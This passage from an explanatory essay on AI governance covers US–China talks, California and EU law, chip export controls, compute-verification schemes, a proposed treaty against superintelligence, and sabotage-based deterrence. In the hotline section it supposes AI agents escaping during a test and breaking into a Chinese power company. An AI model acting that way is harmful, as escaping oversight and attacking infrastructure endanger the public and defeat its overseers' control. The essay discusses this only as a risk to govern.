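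The government has also acted more forcefully at least once. In June, according to the newsletter *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. A government can evidently keep a finished model from customers. That costs the developer money, but it does not stop the developer from using the model internally or training the next one.

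### A hotline with China

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council announced the same steps in nearly the same words, but used "AI" instead of "SI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The next round of talks would be in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026).

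The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents from an American company escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the United States had attacked them. A working hotline would let American officials explain what had happened and help shut the agents down. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, for much the same reason. It did not slow their arms race, and the AI channel would not slow this one. But the AI channel might make a later agreement easier if both sides used it honestly, since rivals in a stag hunt need some reason to trust each other.

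Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped for a risk-notification channel and an exchange of model-testing standards, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant. A treaty would need to define the term, especially now that the American government uses it for both a chatbot and a machine that could outthink everyone.

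After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers many more decisions, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and neither statement limits how capable an AI may be.

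Xi has been more willing than Trump to talk about safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi, in Shenzhen, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it. China has called dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In 2025 it also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But neither government has publicly offered to limit its own AI training. A country that is behind gains from any limit that holds back the leader, though it may fear that a freeze would keep it behind permanently.

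Gilad Abiri suggests in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (财新网, 2026) that the Chinese and US governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would go considerably further than a hotline, because they would place duties on companies in both countries.

### What the law requires

California has the best-known American law on frontier AI. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical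 safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

California's SB 53 does somewhat more than require disclosure, because the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published plan. But the company writes the plan and can revise it as long as it publishes the change and the reasons, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from replacing its old promise to pause. The maximum fine is also negligible for a company worth $1 trillion.

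The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. Few companies would want to lose the European market, but a company willing to leave it could continue training elsewhere.

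China also has binding rules. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their services and pass a security review, though the reviews focus on what content the models may generate.

| Measure | Binding? | What it requires | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | No | Shared principles | None |
| White House Accord | No | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | None directly |
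| US–China incident channel | A political promise | Communication about incidents | None |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Published safety plans, incident reports | None directly |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Can delay or block sales in Europe |
| US chip export controls | Yes | Licences for advanced chips | Slows Chinese developers |

Testing takes time, so a strict testing law would slow releases a little. A direct limit would need something like the federal law Amodei proposed in November, which would include the waiting period for using new models in AI research. It would also let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. The government would have to follow a well-defined process that prevented arbitrary decisions. Lifland has doubts about such judgments, but he prefers a government with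 this power to companies that judge their own products. Both men want these limits to be law, but they are still only a proposal.

### The argument from the lead

Amodei thinks China limits how much the United States can slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his argument that democracies can slow by no more than their companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead. Amodei expects the Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he fears China could use its lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

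By this argument, the United States can delay AI by only the length of its lead before China catches up, whether its companies slow down or stop. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese companies continue as before. The gap closes by half a month every month, so it disappears after 14 months. By then American AI is seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. If American companies stopped completely, China would catch up in seven months, and the delay would be the same.

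At the start of 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Sacks had put the gap at three to six months in June 2025. These estimates compare released models, and American companies keep some of their strongest models private, so the actual American lead may be longer.

Computing power gives the United States a more durable advantage. Anthropic calls the democracies' lead in computing power "substantial", though the company has an interest in policies that preserve that lead. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. But sources define "data centre" differently, and the count does not measure how many AI chips each one contains.

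A seven-month lead would be shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped to gain for alignment research. Lifland thinks the problem is much worse, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Their disagreement is mainly about how hard alignment is. If it needs six more months of work, a seven-month lead is valuable, but if it needs ten years, the United States must reach an agreement with China or accept a large risk.

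Using up the whole lead would also leave the two countries level, and the race models generally predict that the pressure to cut corners is strongest when rivals are close. A cautious government would therefore want to keep part of its lead.

The budget may be larger than the simple calculation suggests. Chinese developers learn from American models and research, so an American slowdown would probably slow them too. If Chinese companies drop to three-quarters speed when American companies drop to half, the gap takes 28 months to close, and the United States gains 14 months instead of seven. Nobody knows how strong this effect is, but it should weaken as Chinese developers approach the frontier and have less to copy.

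Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a lead in AI means as much as Amodei assumes. A country can have the best model and still lack the factories, minerals and energy to build drones in large numbers. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating China's AI as an obedient weapon of the state. An overwhelming American lead could also cause a war. Bauschard cites an FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people.

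These objections are persuasive reasons not to panic over every small change in the rankings. They are weaker if recursive self-improvement turns a lead of a few months into a simultaneous advantage in science, manufacturing and cyberattack. But Katzke and Futerman argue that this is also when the winner is most likely to lose control of its AI.

Sacks draws the opposite conclusion from the small lead. He warned in 2025 that excessive regulation could cede the market to China. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also thinks that slowing down would give China the lead. Overestimating the lead would indeed make a slowdown risky. If the government believes the lead is seven months but it is really three, a six-month slowdown would put China ahead. This is a reason to measure the lead carefully and slow down in stages. It would justify racing at full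 speed only if China were certain to race regardless and if losing to China were worse than the dangers of haste.

### Chips that buy time and cost trust

The main safety argument for export controls is that if the United States could slow China down, it could slow down itself without losing its lead. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Since October 2022 the United States has used this dependence to restrict what China can buy.

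As a hypothetical example, suppose American companies are seven months ahead and the chip controls hold Chinese progress to 80% of American speed. The lead would then grow by about 2.4 months a year, or American companies could slow to 80% of their current speed and stay seven months ahead indefinitely. The controls do seem to hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was not money but the ban on advanced chips.

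The same controls make it harder to negotiate, because Chinese officials could reasonably distrust an American proposal to slow AI together while the United States is trying to slow only China. A new American rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported warm words at the meeting but no settlement on chips.

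In November, Amodei praised the hotline while still calling on the United States to maintain export controls. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier version of his position as an alliance of democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* replies that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, rules must also apply outside such an alliance. It proposes a United Nations process to work out, before the next major advance in AI, how countries could check on each other.

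The United States could use its chip controls to encourage cooperation by offering to relax them if China accepts limits that can be verified. But this offer loses value as China learns to make its own chips, and the controls encourage it to learn faster. Once Chinese factories can supply frontier developers, inspectors will also have a second supply chain to watch.

### How could rivals check each other?

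The agreements under discussion range from a ban on one dangerous use of AI to a halt on all frontier training. A narrow ban is easier to accept because each side gives up less, but it can be harder to verify. An inspector examining a drone cannot easily tell whether its software will wait for a human before firing, and an update could change how it behaves the next day. A ban on all very large training runs would require each side to give up much more, but inspectors would at least know to look for large collections of chips.

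Verification would have to establish where the chips are and what they are doing. Governments could keep a register of chips from the factory onwards and look for unregistered data centres by their size, heat and electricity demand. AI Impacts noted that it is harder to tell what a known data centre is doing.

In "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method that works roughly as follows:

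1. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model weights it is processing.
2. The developer keeps a record of its training runs, including the data and the intermediate versions of each model.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer must show which recorded run produced each fingerprint, and inspectors repeat small parts of the run to check that the record is true.

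A developer could hide a forbidden training run only by keeping the chips it used out of the sample or by faking a record that passes the check. Fingerprints reveal little about a model, so the developer would keep most of its secrets. The method depends on tamper-resistant chips and on inspectors knowing about nearly all of them.

"Verifying International Agreements on AI" (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance. Some use security features inside chips, some use separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several of these at once. But many of the tools do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined opponent, so a treaty signed now would begin with weaker checks than its designers want.

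The lower the limit on training compute, the harder it is to enforce. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, or about 1.3 × 10^22 a year. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 8,000 of these chips a year, and a facility of that size is hard to hide. A run of 10^24 operations would take only about 80 chips over the same period, and they would fit in one room.

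A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a dangerous model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about four and a half years. If AI helped with the research and the halving time fell to five months, the same drop would take less than three years. A government could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to find smaller and smaller facilities.

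### A treaty against superintelligence

In "An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence" (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed a treaty with this leak in mind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted development of more capable AI but let people keep using existing, safe systems.

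The treaty would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, only about three times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 could go ahead under supervision. Members would also move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into registered, monitored facilities. This threshold is so low because 16 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about five years, and 80 could do so in about one.

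Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, so that better methods do not undermine the limit on computing power. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors could interview researchers and reward informants, but a few people with a whiteboard can start work on a new training method, and this leaves much less evidence than a data centre. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they warn that further advances could weaken it and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

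A related proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, models some of its articles on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But according to its notes, even one superintelligence built by a non-member would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. A treaty that must prevent every such case has to apply to countries that refuse to join, and its members would probably have to threaten those countries with sanctions, sabotage or military attack.

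Enforcement on this scale would concentrate power. The coalition would control most of the world's advanced chips, monitor researchers and decide when development could resume. A government could also use the monitoring to spy on its critics' computer use. In one respect the treaty would spread power more evenly than the race does, because no company or country could use superintelligence to dominate the others. But the people who controlled the halt might be tempted to exempt themselves from it. Independent courts and a published rule for lifting the halt would reduce this danger, but no higher authority could make the two rival superpowers leading the treaty obey them.

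### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project regards this treaty as one possible deal with China. According to Lifland, the group would seek a deal by having the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume work as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

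The plan resembles the temporary halt Irving proposed for a single company, and makes sense in a stag hunt for the same reasons. Chinese leaders who doubt American intentions would learn more from a real pause than from another statement about shared risks. A three-month pause would use less than half of a seven-month lead and allow more time for negotiation than a summit.

The plan has two main weaknesses. China might negotiate slowly on purpose while it caught up, so the United States would need a deadline and a good estimate of its remaining lead. China would also have to believe that the pause was real. American data centres would continue to serve customers, so from outside they would look as busy as before. METR and the other evaluators inside the companies could confirm that research had stopped, but Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American nonprofit. The two governments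 might have to agree on some form of inspection before China would believe that research had paused.

A pause ordered from Washington would also give a president the power to stop and restart the whole industry. It would concentrate less power than the treaty, because it would not require monitoring the rest of the world. But a president could use that power to punish an unfriendly company, so a clear legal process would matter here too.

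### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other without an agreement. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They named it after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because the other could still strike back.

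If one state tried to build a superintelligence that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that corrupted a training run, then attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. A government that expected this would have little to gain from racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are already vulnerable enough for such deterrence to work. They propose to strengthen it by making clear which acts would provoke which response, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

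Deterrence is attractive because it requires no trust. But each side must know what the other is doing, and spies would have to supply the information that inspectors provide under a treaty. In nuclear deterrence, a country responds to an attack that everyone can see, but with AI it would have to act before its rival succeeded, on evidence that a certain training run was about to produce something decisive. Intelligence agencies badly misjudged the number of Soviet missiles, and progress in AI is much harder to measure. A false alarm could lead one nuclear power to bomb another.

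A threshold for attack would also be hard to define, because AI improves in many small steps and a state could reasonably hesitate to risk a war over any one of them. If dangerous training runs came to need fewer chips, a developer could spread its work over many small sites, and saboteurs might not find them all. Deterrence would not restrain what a government did at home with AI just below the threshold. And because the threat works only while each project remains vulnerable, both sides would have reason to hide and fortify their data centres, which would make inspections harder to agree on later.
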